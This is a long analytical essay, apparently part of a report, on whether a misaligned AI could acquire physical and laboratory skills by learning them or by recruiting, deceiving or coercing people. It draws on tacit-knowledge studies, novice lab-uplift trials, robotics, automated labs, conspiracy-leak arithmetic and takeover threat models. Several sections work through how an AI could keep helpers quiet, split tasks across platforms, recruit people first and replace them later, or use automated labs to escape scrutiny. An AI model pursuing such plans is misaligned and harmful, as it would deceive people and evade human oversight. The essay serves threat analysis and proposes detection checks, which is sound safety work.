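An AI that learned a skill itself, through text, simulation, robots or automated laboratories, would not have to pay, frighten or mislead a specialist. The Mongols seem never to have replaced their foreign engineers this way, since they were still sending for more sixty years after the first ones joined them. An AI might find learning the skill easier than the Mongols would have, because it can read almost everything engineers have written and can copy what it learns. It might also find it harder, because it has no body of its own, while any Mongol soldier could at least do simple physical work such as pulling a rope.

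### Three parts of a practical skill

A practical skill has a part that people can write down, a part they have to practise, and a part that needs a body or equipment. For a counterweight catapult, a manual can give the length of the throwing arm and the weight to hang from it. A builder who can tell from a beam's creak that it is about to split probably learned this by hearing beams split. A builder with both kinds of knowledge still can't throw a stone without timber, rope and somebody to haul.

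A language model learns by predicting text, so it picks up mostly the written part of a skill, but it can learn that part very well. METR (2026), a group that measures what AI systems can do, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Some of what scientists learn about troubleshooting at the bench evidently gets into writing, perhaps because they publish methods and answer each other's questions online. Such a model still lacks the experience of doing something by hand, seeing it go wrong and trying again.

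Published text also makes laboratory work look tidier than it is. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks built on raw results. OpenAI created the test because existing ones use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous pictures that technicians see every day. A model that learned from those papers would lack the same examples.

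AI models help beginners a great deal when the job is mostly reading and calculating. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems that need only a computer. Those with ordinary internet access got about 5 per cent right, and those who also had language models got over 17 per cent. The two groups did about equally well only on a set of long-form virology questions.

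### The laser that nobody could build from a paper

*The TEA Set*, by the sociologist Collins (1974), is the classic study of what writing leaves out. Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. The laser was small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed the people there.

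Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published by then. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or hired someone who had worked there. Four of the twelve transfers of information he mapped between laboratories involved a person moving for a long period.

Even a visit often wasn't enough, because the people who had built the lasers didn't know which details mattered. One laser depended on a property of its transformer that everyone had thought insignificant. The original builders of another version supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium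 banister rail, and both lasers worked. One British group made what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run, and gave up.

Scientists deliberately withheld some of the missing information, so not all of it was tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and made clear that this was intentional. An AI that got into a laboratory's private files could recover what its scientists had held back. But the files would not contain what the scientists had never noticed, such as the importance of the transformer, and Collins counts internal reports among the written sources that had not been enough for anyone.

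Scientists could probably write down more than they do. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes researchers who spent years trying to repeat measurements that a Russian group had made two decades earlier. Collins stresses how much personal contact mattered, but he also suggests that a small addition to experimental reports would help others repeat results. If so, some of what scientists now learn through practice could be written down, and an AI would benefit from the fuller documentation.

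### Can practice replace a teacher?

The Canadians who built the first laser had nobody to visit, and got it working by trial and error after other people had assured them that the principle could not work. Collins accepts that another laboratory could reinvent the device without reading about it, and notes that a British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. His study is therefore strong evidence that articles alone were a poor way to learn, but not that a newcomer needs a teacher.

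MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, apply the same idea to whole countries. They argue that if governments stopped designing nuclear weapons and the designers died without successors, the weapons would be "uninvented" in a qualified sense. Anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent some of the work rather than simply copy it. Reinvention is slower than copying, but it has worked before. An article in The Independent also allows for this, saying that even an experienced scientist may need either face-to-face instruction or long trial and error.

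Some researchers think the barrier is lower than this suggests. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb. An essay in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs disagrees, arguing that people without some skill in the field can't tell when an AI's guidance is wrong, and that a written method usually needs changes to work in a different place.

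These positions are closer than they look. The Norwegian case refutes the claim that a determined amateur always fails, but like the stories of successful conquerors, it doesn't show how many others tried and failed. The essay's point about judging advice applies most strongly to a beginner's first attempts, because someone who can see whether an experiment worked will eventually learn which advice was bad.

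How long an AI would take to learn a skill by trial and error depends on the time and resources each attempt takes and on how much a failure reveals. A laser either produces a beam or it doesn't, and a laboratory can try again within days or weeks. If a culture takes two weeks to fail, one bench allows only 26 attempts a year, however fast the AI thinks. Simulation would avoid the wait if somebody understood the process well enough to simulate it. One of the laser builders told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how his device worked. A simulation based on the wrong theory would have misled an AI about how to build the laser.

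### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models could guide untrained people through real laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory near Boston. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups received only safety training and some general advice on using language models. Participants could attempt five tasks as often as they liked, three of which formed the core sequence.

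The main question was how many people would finish all three core tasks. The researchers had guessed the answer when they planned the trial, and had also collected forecasts from subject experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting.

| Share finishing the core tasks | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Average forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
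| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four of the 77 people with the models finished, as did five of the 76 without, a difference too small to be meaningful. But the trial was also too small to rule out a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated that people with a model would be about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling, although the researchers put the probability that the models helped at about 85 per cent. People with the models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

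The models seemed to help most with growing cells. About 69 per cent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The success rate without AI may matter more to the argument about tacit knowledge. Scientists usually learn this work from a mentor, because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the beginners without AI managed it in eight weeks with no teacher. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, so watching someone do the work may have taught them part of what a mentor would.

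In METR's account of the trial, one of its senior authors writes that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, but warns that such trials might underestimate or overestimate what happens outside them. One reason to suspect an underestimate is that the novices were in charge, and the models could help only with what they were asked about. Forty per cent of the participants with models never uploaded a picture. An AI agent directing an untrained person could require a photograph after every step, so the trial is an imperfect guide to how well an AI could use such a helper.

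The result may be an overestimate because the researchers supplied the laboratory and everything in it. Participants had to choose the right materials from a list, but they didn't have to buy them or set up the equipment.

### Bad hands or bad advice?

The trial's low success rate could mean that the novices were clumsy or that the models' instructions were wrong. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They looked closely at DNA assembly, which begins with choosing materials and a method, a step that can be done entirely on a computer.

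The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as asking for the right materials. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) completed the task, so it looked as though the other 44 had failed at the hands-on work. But many had asked for both right and wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people who used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 per cent, about twice the original rate.

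So part of the failure was in the written part of the skill, where AI models are supposed to be strong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice. They say that 2026 models no longer make several of the most serious mistakes, and they expect future trials to find a larger benefit. That seems likely for this task, though better answers to old questions may not lead to more successes in a laboratory. Seventeen of the 29 people who had chosen correctly still failed, and people who chose correctly may have been more able than average.

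Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. METR argues for running one about every six months, and notes that developers released four leading models while this trial was under way. It puts the cost at $1.9 million, and says that finding people who can run such trials well is harder than paying for them. The more relevant test for an AI acting alone would replace the novices with a robot or an automated laboratory.

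### Teaching a robot

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a type of model that predicts a robot's next movement, much as a language model predicts the next word. It works from camera images and an instruction such as "put the tube in the rack". Some of its training examples come from people steering a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements.

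These recordings are much scarcer than text. People have written things down for thousands of years, but until recently hardly anyone had a reason to record how hard their fingers pressed on a test tube. Perlo and colleagues call data a traditional bottleneck for robots and say shared datasets now partly relieve it.

If a robot learns to handle fragile cells by imitating a skilled technician, the AI still needs the technician, but only until the demonstration has been recorded. This would be closer to Theophylact's story of Busas, who supposedly taught the Avars to build a siege engine, which they then copied, than to the Mongols' repeated conscription of engineers.

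Simulation needs fewer demonstrations. A virtual robot tries different movements, a program calculates the results, and training reinforces the movements that work. The virtual robot can drop a tube thousands of times overnight without breaking anything. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* argues that software limits today's robots more than hardware does, and credits simulation with impressive recent progress. Perlo and colleagues are more cautious about both claims, writing that developers are only slowly pairing the new models with hardware good enough to use them, and that robots trained in simulation often fail to behave as intended outside it, a problem known as the reality gap.

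The gap is probably widest for the skills of siege engineers and laboratory technicians. A simulator can calculate the path of a rigid arm quite accurately, because engineers know the equations. It is much harder to simulate a wet glove sticking to a plastic lid, or cells starting to clump.

By 2025, robots had completed half-marathons and unpacked groceries with little prior context. Unpacking groceries is more relevant because the robot has to handle objects it hasn't encountered before. But a robot that succeeds in one demonstration can still be a bad technician. If it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, it will complete a twenty-step procedure without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time. Robots have had another year to improve since 2025. To judge whether one could do a technician's work, people would need its success rates in rooms and with materials it had not trained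 on, preferably measured by independent testers.

### Laboratories run by AI models

An automated laboratory avoids much of this difficulty by arranging the work to suit simple machines. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) describes the one at Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company. One-armed robots stand in glass cases, and a track carries equipment between them. An AI system turns the design of an experiment into instructions that the robots can follow without understanding what they see, so the AI can work there without any dexterity of its own.

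In a joint project with OpenAI, Ginkgo let GPT-5 design experiments as well, to find a cheaper recipe for producing a protein in a test mixture instead of in living cells. Over six rounds, GPT-5 proposed recipes, the robots tried them, and the results went back to the model. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the project ran more than 36,000 experiments in six months and cut the cost of a gram of the protein to $422, from a previous best of $698. That is about 200 experiments a day, so trial and error doesn't have to be slow where machines can run many attempts at once.

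However, people did much of the work. They chose the problem, decided that GPT-5 should search for cheaper mixtures, and set the limits of the search. The largest improvement came in the third round, when the team gave the model internet access, a computer and tools for analysing data. They also switched to better DNA and an improved cell extract in that round, so nobody can tell from this how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5. The two companies, which each had something to sell, measured the result themselves, and the paper had not been peer reviewed by June 2026.

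The task also suited an AI because each experiment produced a number that showed whether the recipe was better. Much research doesn't produce such a number. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of laboratories working on drugs and genetics, and asked AI agents what to do next, giving them only the information that the scientists had at the time. Biologists checked the tasks, and each answer was marked against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided.

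GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 per cent of the criteria on average and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 per cent, while the other three agents scored between 18 and 30 per cent. These are recent models, so the result is more up to date than most evidence about AI in laboratories. But it comes from Gamow Labs, a company that is looking for partners in this field, and the sample is small. The researchers also made tasks harder if an AI could pass them easily, and an agent could lose marks for a good idea if the laboratory's own decision was not the best one available.

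The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely picked the right next one. A one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the relevant knowledge. Collins found something similar among the laser builders, who could have listed every component without knowing that the transformer was the one to worry about. Experience seems to teach people which of the things they know matters at a given moment. The effect of the hint also suggests that an AI might need very little from a specialist at such a moment, perhaps one remark about where to look.

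Few companies seem to rely on AI at the bench yet. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, in which 54 per cent saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork, 13 per cent in automating workflows and experiments, and 1 per cent in the wet lab. The published shares add up to less than 100 per cent, which suggests that each person chose only one answer. If so, hardly anyone thought AI helped most at the bench, but some who chose other answers may have found it useful there too.

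An AI could use an automated laboratory without owning one. In March 2026 Ginkgo opened a service that lets scientists describe a procedure in ordinary language and get an immediate price for running it on the company's robots. An AI agent could easily write such a request. Ginkgo could still ask who the customer was, and the agent would depend on the company's staff to keep the machines working. But no technician would need to carry out the procedure by hand, so fewer people might have a reason to wonder what it was for.

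### What changes once an AI has the skill?

Software can be copied exactly, while every new human expert needs training. If an AI has learned to operate a laboratory robot well, copying the numbers that make up its model to another computer gives a second instance the same skill, perhaps within minutes. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the full course took each person 156 hours over 39 sessions. A hundred beginners would need 15,600 hours in total, and on the trial's figures about a third of them would still be unable to grow cells at the end, even with help from AI.

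Copying would also remove the need to move experts. Some British laboratories learned to build the laser only by bringing in a person for a long stay, and Qubilai had to wait for two engineers to cross Asia. An AI could send the skill over a network. MacKenzie and Spinardi expect skills to be lost when weapons designers die or retire, but an AI could keep a spare copy on a disk.

Some of what an AI learns could be passed on without copying the model. When GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots found a cheaper mixture, the result was a recipe that any other model could read. An automated laboratory can therefore turn knowledge that somebody once had to gain by practice into written instructions.

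A perfect copy also has the same faults as the original. If one instance wrongly treats precise machining of the electrodes as necessary, all of them will, and a hundred instances checking each other's work may all miss the mistake. The British laboratories wasted money and months by not talking to one another, but because they worked separately, one of them discovered that roughly filed electrodes were good enough.

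A copied skill also doesn't always work in a new place. The British group copied a working laser as exactly as it could, but its copy wouldn't run. A model that has learned on one robot arm may need more practice on an arm with different joints, or in a laboratory where the lids are stiffer. This practice should usually take less time than learning from scratch, but it has to happen on the actual equipment.

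Above all, copying an AI doesn't supply machines, materials or sites. A hundred skilled instances sharing one robot can do no more bench work than the robot can, although they might plan it better. Each additional laboratory needs a building, power, working instruments and a supplier willing to deliver chemicals. Ginkgo's founders knew what they wanted to build, but for their first five years they couldn't raise venture capital and bought equipment on eBay.

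*If Anyone Builds It* suggests that other people may solve this problem for the AI. Companies might put AI systems in charge of fleets of robots because it is profitable, or an AI might take control of the robots by hacking. The longer such an AI takes to arrive, the more robots there will be. This is reasonable for robots in general, but a warehouse robot can't grow cells, and owners who notice a robot behaving oddly can easily unplug it. An AI that has learned a technician's skill would still need continued access to a suitable laboratory, and for now the people who own and repair the laboratory can take that access away.

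## When would recruiting people serve an AI better than learning the skill?

Recruiting suits an AI that needs a skill once and soon, and can check the resulting work. An AI that will need the skill for years or in many places has more reason to learn it. An AI that wanted one circuit board designed would probably hire a designer. If it wanted to run ten laboratories at once, it would have to either recruit at least ten technicians who could all keep quiet or learn the work once and copy what it had learned.

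In this comparison of the routes, E marks an entry that rests on a recorded case or an experiment, and J marks a judgement.

| | Hiring | Coercion | Persuasion or deception | Direct learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Quick for errands (E), slower for laboratory work (J) | Quick for a password, slow for a design (J) | Minutes for a small favour (E), weeks to win trust (J) | Quick for what people have written down (E), slow for bench skills (J) |
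| Cost | About $25 for an errand (E), thousands for a contract study (J) | Little money (J) | Little money (J) | High at first, low for each extra copy (J) |
| Exposure | Grows with the skill involved, because suppliers ask more questions (J) | High, because the victim knows something is wrong (J) | Low if nobody has a reason to check (J), higher with people whose job is checking (E) | Low if the AI controls the equipment (J) |
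| Ability to check the work | Good for files and photographs (E), poor for living cells (J) | Good for access, poor for skilled work that an expert may sabotage (J) | Same as hiring, with less risk of sabotage (J) | Good if each attempt gives a clear result (E) |
| Lasting dependence | Lasts until the employer can copy the skill (E) | From a few years to several decades (E) | Needs renewing, because persuasion fades (E) | Little on experts, but still on equipment and repairs (E) |

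Most of the judgements concern skilled work, because few recorded cases of AI recruitment involve it. Most are errands, clicks and conversations. Some entries marked E also have weak support. The entry on people whose job is checking relies on two open-source maintainers who refused. The evidence on dependence, for both hiring and coercion, comes from states, which, unlike an AI, had people of their own to train.

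An AI could also combine recruiting with learning, for instance by hiring a technician just long enough to record her work for a robot to imitate. The robot results so far don't establish that this would work.

### How many helpers can keep a secret?

Suppose each helper has the same probability, p, of revealing the project before it is finished, independently of the others. One helper keeps the secret with probability 1 − p, so n helpers all keep it with probability (1 − p)^n. The values of p in this example are invented.

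| Number of helpers | Chance of secrecy if p is 2% | Chance of secrecy if p is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 36% | 95% |
| 200 | 2% | 82% |

If each helper independently has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the project, it is more likely than not to be exposed once it has 35 helpers. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, that takes 693 helpers. Any argument about whether an AI could hide a project of a given size therefore depends heavily on this probability, which nobody has measured.

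The calculation also shows what an AI would gain by learning. Suppose it needs a skill at ten sites, with five helpers at each. If p is 2 per cent, the chance that all fifty helpers keep the secret is 36 per cent. If the AI could learn the skill from the first five and then copy it, the chance would rise to 90 per cent. The real gain would be smaller, because people at the other nine sites might notice something.

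The people who could report an AI include those who turned it down as well as those who agreed to help. If the AI had to approach ten people for each one who agreed, recruiting five helpers would mean fifty people could report it. Former helpers count too, since they can talk after the AI has stopped paying them. An AI that kept replacing its helpers to stop any of them learning too much would therefore keep increasing the number of people who knew something.

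### Why helpers don't leak independently

Real helpers often share clues. If a newspaper describes a similar scheme and all fifty helpers read it, they may all become suspicious at once. This could make secrecy more likely. If each helper's chance of talking, p, stays at 2 per cent but either all fifty talk or none do, the project stays secret 98 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent if they act independently. But shared clues also tend to raise p, because two helpers who compare notes may work out something that neither could have worked out alone.

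An investigator with one record of the AI's payments can look for everyone else paid from the same account and ask them what they did. A helper who would never have gone to the police may well answer an officer's questions. One weak suspicion can therefore make every other helper much more likely to reveal something.

The formula assumes that the first report ends the project, so the AI's chances are better than it suggests if the authorities disbelieve early reports. Suppose they act only after three helpers have come forward. With p at 2 per cent, a project with fifty helpers would then escape action 92 per cent of the time, and one with two hundred would escape it 24 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent.

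Authorities sometimes ignore warnings. Between 1992 and 1997, Frederic Whitehurst of the FBI's forensic laboratory wrote several hundred letters to his superiors about unsound methods there. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) reports that they ignored the letters and that he made the problem public in 1998.

### What do past conspiracies say about the risk?

Grimes modeled how conspiracies leak in order to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the moon landings. He assumed that leaks happen at random and that any leak ends the conspiracy. The chance of exposure within t years is 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)), where N is the number of conspirators and p is each one's chance of leaking in a year. The term (1 − p)^N is the earlier secrecy calculation applied to a single year.

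He estimated p from three conspiracies that came to light. The first was PRISM, a US National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee experiment, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis. The third was the scandal that Whitehurst exposed.

| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated chance of a leak, per person per year |
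|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes meant these rates as lower bounds, and used the lowest to favour the conspirators. Even so, he found that a secret involving hundreds of thousands of people would probably come out within four years. But in his model, with a 5 per cent risk of exposure, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years, and 125 people could keep one for a century. An AI with fifty helpers would run a risk of between 0.02 and 1.2 per cent over a year, depending on which case's rate is used.

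Grimes built the model to show that vast plots fall apart, but it also suggests that an AI with only a few dozen helpers would have a better chance of keeping its plan secret. Similarly, Ross (2022) argues in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that the difficulty of keeping secrets can't rule out conspiracy theories about a small plot that never needs new members.

The rates are very uncertain. Grimes knowingly counted whole workforces, including people who knew nothing of the secret. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that the number involved in PRISM might have been in the hundreds or even the tens. The estimated rate rises as the headcount falls. If the FBI case involved only the 28 hair analysts at its centre, rather than 500 forensic staff, Grimes's formula gives 0.44 per cent a year, and the risk for an AI with fifty helpers rises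 from 1.2 to 18 per cent. Twenty-eight is probably too few, since Whitehurst exposed problems well beyond hair analysis, but the example shows how heavily the estimate depends on a guessed headcount.

There is also an error in the other direction. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that nobody can count the conspiracies that never came to light. If there are many, Grimes's cases make secrets look harder to keep than they are. Grimes accepts that his sample may have this bias, but thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it. Historians of conquest have the opposite problem, because they hear about the successes and miss the failures.

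Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith's observation that none of the three whistle-blowers was a conspirator. Snowden, Whitehurst and Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee experiment, each worked for the institution concerned and came across what others were doing. An AI would therefore have to worry about a hired technician's colleagues as well as the technician. Helpers who don't know the purpose make it even harder to count the people who could expose the plan. Grimes leaves them out in principle because they have no secret to give away, but one of them could still post a photograph whose significance someone else recognizes.

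The mathematics also had a mistake, though it matters less here. In some of Grimes's examples, as the conspirators gradually die off, the calculated chance that the secret has come out rises and then falls, which is impossible. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) noticed this within days and added, in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, that the results for groups of a fixed size were unaffected. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses a corrected formula that adds up the risk over time. The 2016 version also never allows more than one expected leak a year, so a plot involving everyone on Earth would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting its first year. This limit makes almost no difference for fifty helpers.

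The rate based on 28 analysts is about a thousand times the lowest published rate, and that range is too wide to show whether fifty helpers would be safe. The true rate for an AI's helpers is probably near the top of the range or above it, because Grimes's cases come from government bodies, where talking could end a career and, at the NSA, lead to prison. Strangers hired online have much less to lose. But Hagen notes that many conspiracies need only brief secrecy. An AI that used each helper for one afternoon and finished within a month might not be affected by a leak a year later.

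### Recruit first, replace later

In May 2025 the research institute RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team considered nuclear war, engineered pandemics and gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, though not impossible, and that an AI would need four things:

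- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

If it lacked any of these, the team concluded, it would fail.

The last two requirements are in tension, since the AI has to be good at using people and also able to do without them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) explains why both are on the list. To do anything physical, an AI would need either human help or robots that can do general work. But if it killed enough people, the infrastructure it runs on would almost certainly shut down.

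The obvious way to meet both requirements is to recruit people first and replace them later. People would do the physical work while robots were still poor at it, and some of that work could be building better robots. The study doesn't propose this sequence, but an AI without capable robots could hardly follow another. The Soviet Union similarly used German rocket specialists first and replaced them later. The Mongols kept relying on recruits and did very well, but they weren't trying to do without people altogether.

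Replacing people would be much harder than recruiting them, because an AI that wanted to survive alone would have to replace the workers in all the industries that keep it running. It could hardly do this in secret with a few dozen helpers. But it might not need to, because companies may automate these industries anyway to save money. The workers who installed the robots would then have nothing to reveal, since they would be doing their normal jobs for an ordinary company.

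The Existential Risk Observatory replied that RAND had used the wrong threshold, because people who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. It cites the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people and was followed by the surrender of a country of nine million, and calculates this as about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. Once an AI had control, it could make people work for it and take as long as it liked over anything else. The Observatory adds that an AI could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire the people it needed.

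This is a convincing objection to treating extinction as the test. An AI that needs maintainers could still take over, because the maintainers would still be there. Rotterdam is a weaker guide to how easily a takeover could happen. Germany already had an army in the Netherlands and could have bombed another city the next day. The bombing finished a conquest that soldiers had begun, and an AI with no army would have to give people some other reason to think resistance was useless.

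The reply also changes the sequence, since an AI that wanted control could stop after the recruiting stage and continue to depend on people, as the Mongols did. It would then have to keep them working, and they could still refuse.

### Is needing people a safeguard?

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the possibility that others would refuse to help has restrained people who wanted power. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers. Soldiers have often refused to take part in coups, and whistle-blowers make it harder for companies to get away with wrongdoing. Davidson and colleagues also cite the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned instead.

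A third official then carried out the order, so the refusals didn't save the prosecutor's job. But they were public and caused an outcry, and Nixon resigned within ten months. A refusal can matter even when someone else will do the job, provided other people hear about it.

Davidson and colleagues expect automation to weaken this restraint. A leader whose soldiers and officials were AI systems loyal only to him wouldn't need to win anyone over, and a strike would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' work. Their report is mainly about people who use AI to seize power, and it assumes systems far more capable than those of 2025. The argument applies at least as well to a misaligned AI, which starts with no human supporters and would need none if machines did everything.

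Until then, how much protection the need for people gives depends a good deal on whether they understand what they are helping with. A soldier ordered to surround the parliament knows what is going on and can refuse, but a technician given a protocol and a numbered flask has no reason to. Understanding isn't always enough, though. The Chinese engineers could see which cities their catapults were hitting and still served Chinggis Khan.

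Recruiting is also easier when an AI needs fewer people. A coup needs at least some battalions, and many of their soldiers will have friends and relatives on the other side. An AI that needed only five specialists could look for five who were greedy, frightened or easily fooled. The need for human help is therefore a fairly good safeguard against projects that require hundreds of people who know the purpose, but a poor one when a handful who don't know it would be enough.

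It may also be possible to detect when the safeguard is weakening. RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* recommends testing when AI systems shrink "decisive coalitions", groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A company could similarly count how many people have to approve a dangerous purchase. If that number fell from four to one, the company would have lost much of its protection, even if all four people still worked there.

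### Checks that would make recruitment harder

Some practical suggestions follow, though they are inferences from the cases and the arithmetic and not the results of trials.

If an AI splits a project into fifty tasks, each worker sees only one, but the hiring platform may see all fifty and the account that paid for them. The platform could look for tasks that are harmless separately but worrying together. It could also tell workers when a post arrived through software, which RentAHuman failed to do. An AI could spread its tasks over several platforms so that no single one sees the whole project. Platforms could catch this by comparing records, but they would be sharing information about many honest customers.

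Specialist suppliers have a different weakness, since an agent that works for a real company will pass a check on the company. For unusual or dangerous orders, a supplier could ask for a named person who can explain the purpose, then call that person on a number it had found itself. Suppliers would also do better if they told one another about orders they had refused. If each of ten suppliers independently refused a suspicious order nine times out of ten, an AI that tried them all would still have a 65 per cent chance of finding one that accepted. The chance would be lower if the suppliers used the same screening rules, because they would tend to refuse the same orders.

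Whitehurst's letters went to the people with the most reason to ignore them, so a channel for reporting suspicions should lead outside the employer. It should also keep reports that are too weak to act on, because a technician's puzzling order and a courier's parcel may mean something only when somebody puts them together. In the earlier example with fifty helpers, acting on the first report instead of the third cut the AI's chance of success from 92 per cent to 36.

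Some of the most useful witnesses will have broken the law themselves. Krook's proposal to make hired workers strictly liable would give those already involved a reason to keep quiet. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by sparing people who come forward early.

Acting on every first report would take investigators a lot of work, and nearly all the reports would be mistaken. If one honest job in a thousand led to a false alarm, a million honest jobs would produce a thousand false reports, and perhaps one more report would concern a misaligned AI. Investigators could follow up every report only if the first step were quick, such as phoning the person named on the order.

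## Where does the analogy break down?

Conquerors usually recruited engineers after they had won battles and taken territory, whereas an AI would have to recruit its first specialists before it had any force. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has written for years about self-driving cars and other robots, doubts that intelligence turns into physical power as easily as many AI researchers fear. His argument is strongest when applied to this first round of recruitment.

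### Starting without an army

Lee, in a discussion with readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers who exist only as software, and asks how it would build an army big enough to defeat everyone else. It would need a permit for a large factory almost anywhere in the developed world, and the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive and ask what the factory was for. Workers with the right skills would figure out what they were making, and some would report it. If the AI chose a deserted island, it would first have to build a port and an airport, and governments would probably notice the deliveries. Small workshops around the world could make many small arms, but a global war also requires heavy equipment from large plants.

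Lee was replying to Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, which argues that AI systems no cleverer than people might still overpower civilisation through numbers and resources. His reply also holds for much cleverer systems, because better planning doesn't remove the need for permits or stop a welder from telling others about the work.

In another reply in the same discussion, a commenter, apparently Lee again, addresses the conquest analogy directly. The commenter argues that Europeans were no more intelligent than the peoples of the Americas but arrived with cannon and muskets (and diseases), and that without these weapons they would have needed decades to make guns from scratch. The siege engineers are a partial counterexample, since the Mongols acquired a technology they hadn't brought with them, although they had brought an army.

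Lee also points out that hackers have rarely caused serious physical damage. In *Why all your biggest fears about AI ... might be wrong*, an interview with Faster, Please!, he recalls that Russian hackers shut down part of Ukraine's electricity grid in 2015. Engineers bypassed the computers and restored power within hours.

In a later discussion on Understanding AI, replies that also seem to be Lee's extend this scepticism to recruiting. Much of what an AI would need to know is scattered across whole organisations, and workers couldn't put some of it into words. If a stranger starts asking several people at one company oddly specific questions, the company will probably notice and tell them to stop answering. Lee also argues that an AI would be bad at persuasion because it starts with no friends and can't meet anyone face to face.

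Lee's claim about persuasion has held up least well. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models out-argued elite debaters by text, and the protests over GPT-4o showed that a chatbot can have many friends. The rest of Lee's case is strong against an AI trying to raise an army, but weaker against a small laboratory project, which doesn't need a port and might need only five people. Lee partly accepts this. He told Faster, Please! that it wasn't impossible for AI to help somebody create a killer virus, and that the solution was to regulate biology laboratories.

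The Ukrainian example also depends on engineers who could reach the equipment and knew how to run it without the computers. A power company that automates its control rooms and lays off those engineers will have a harder time recovering.

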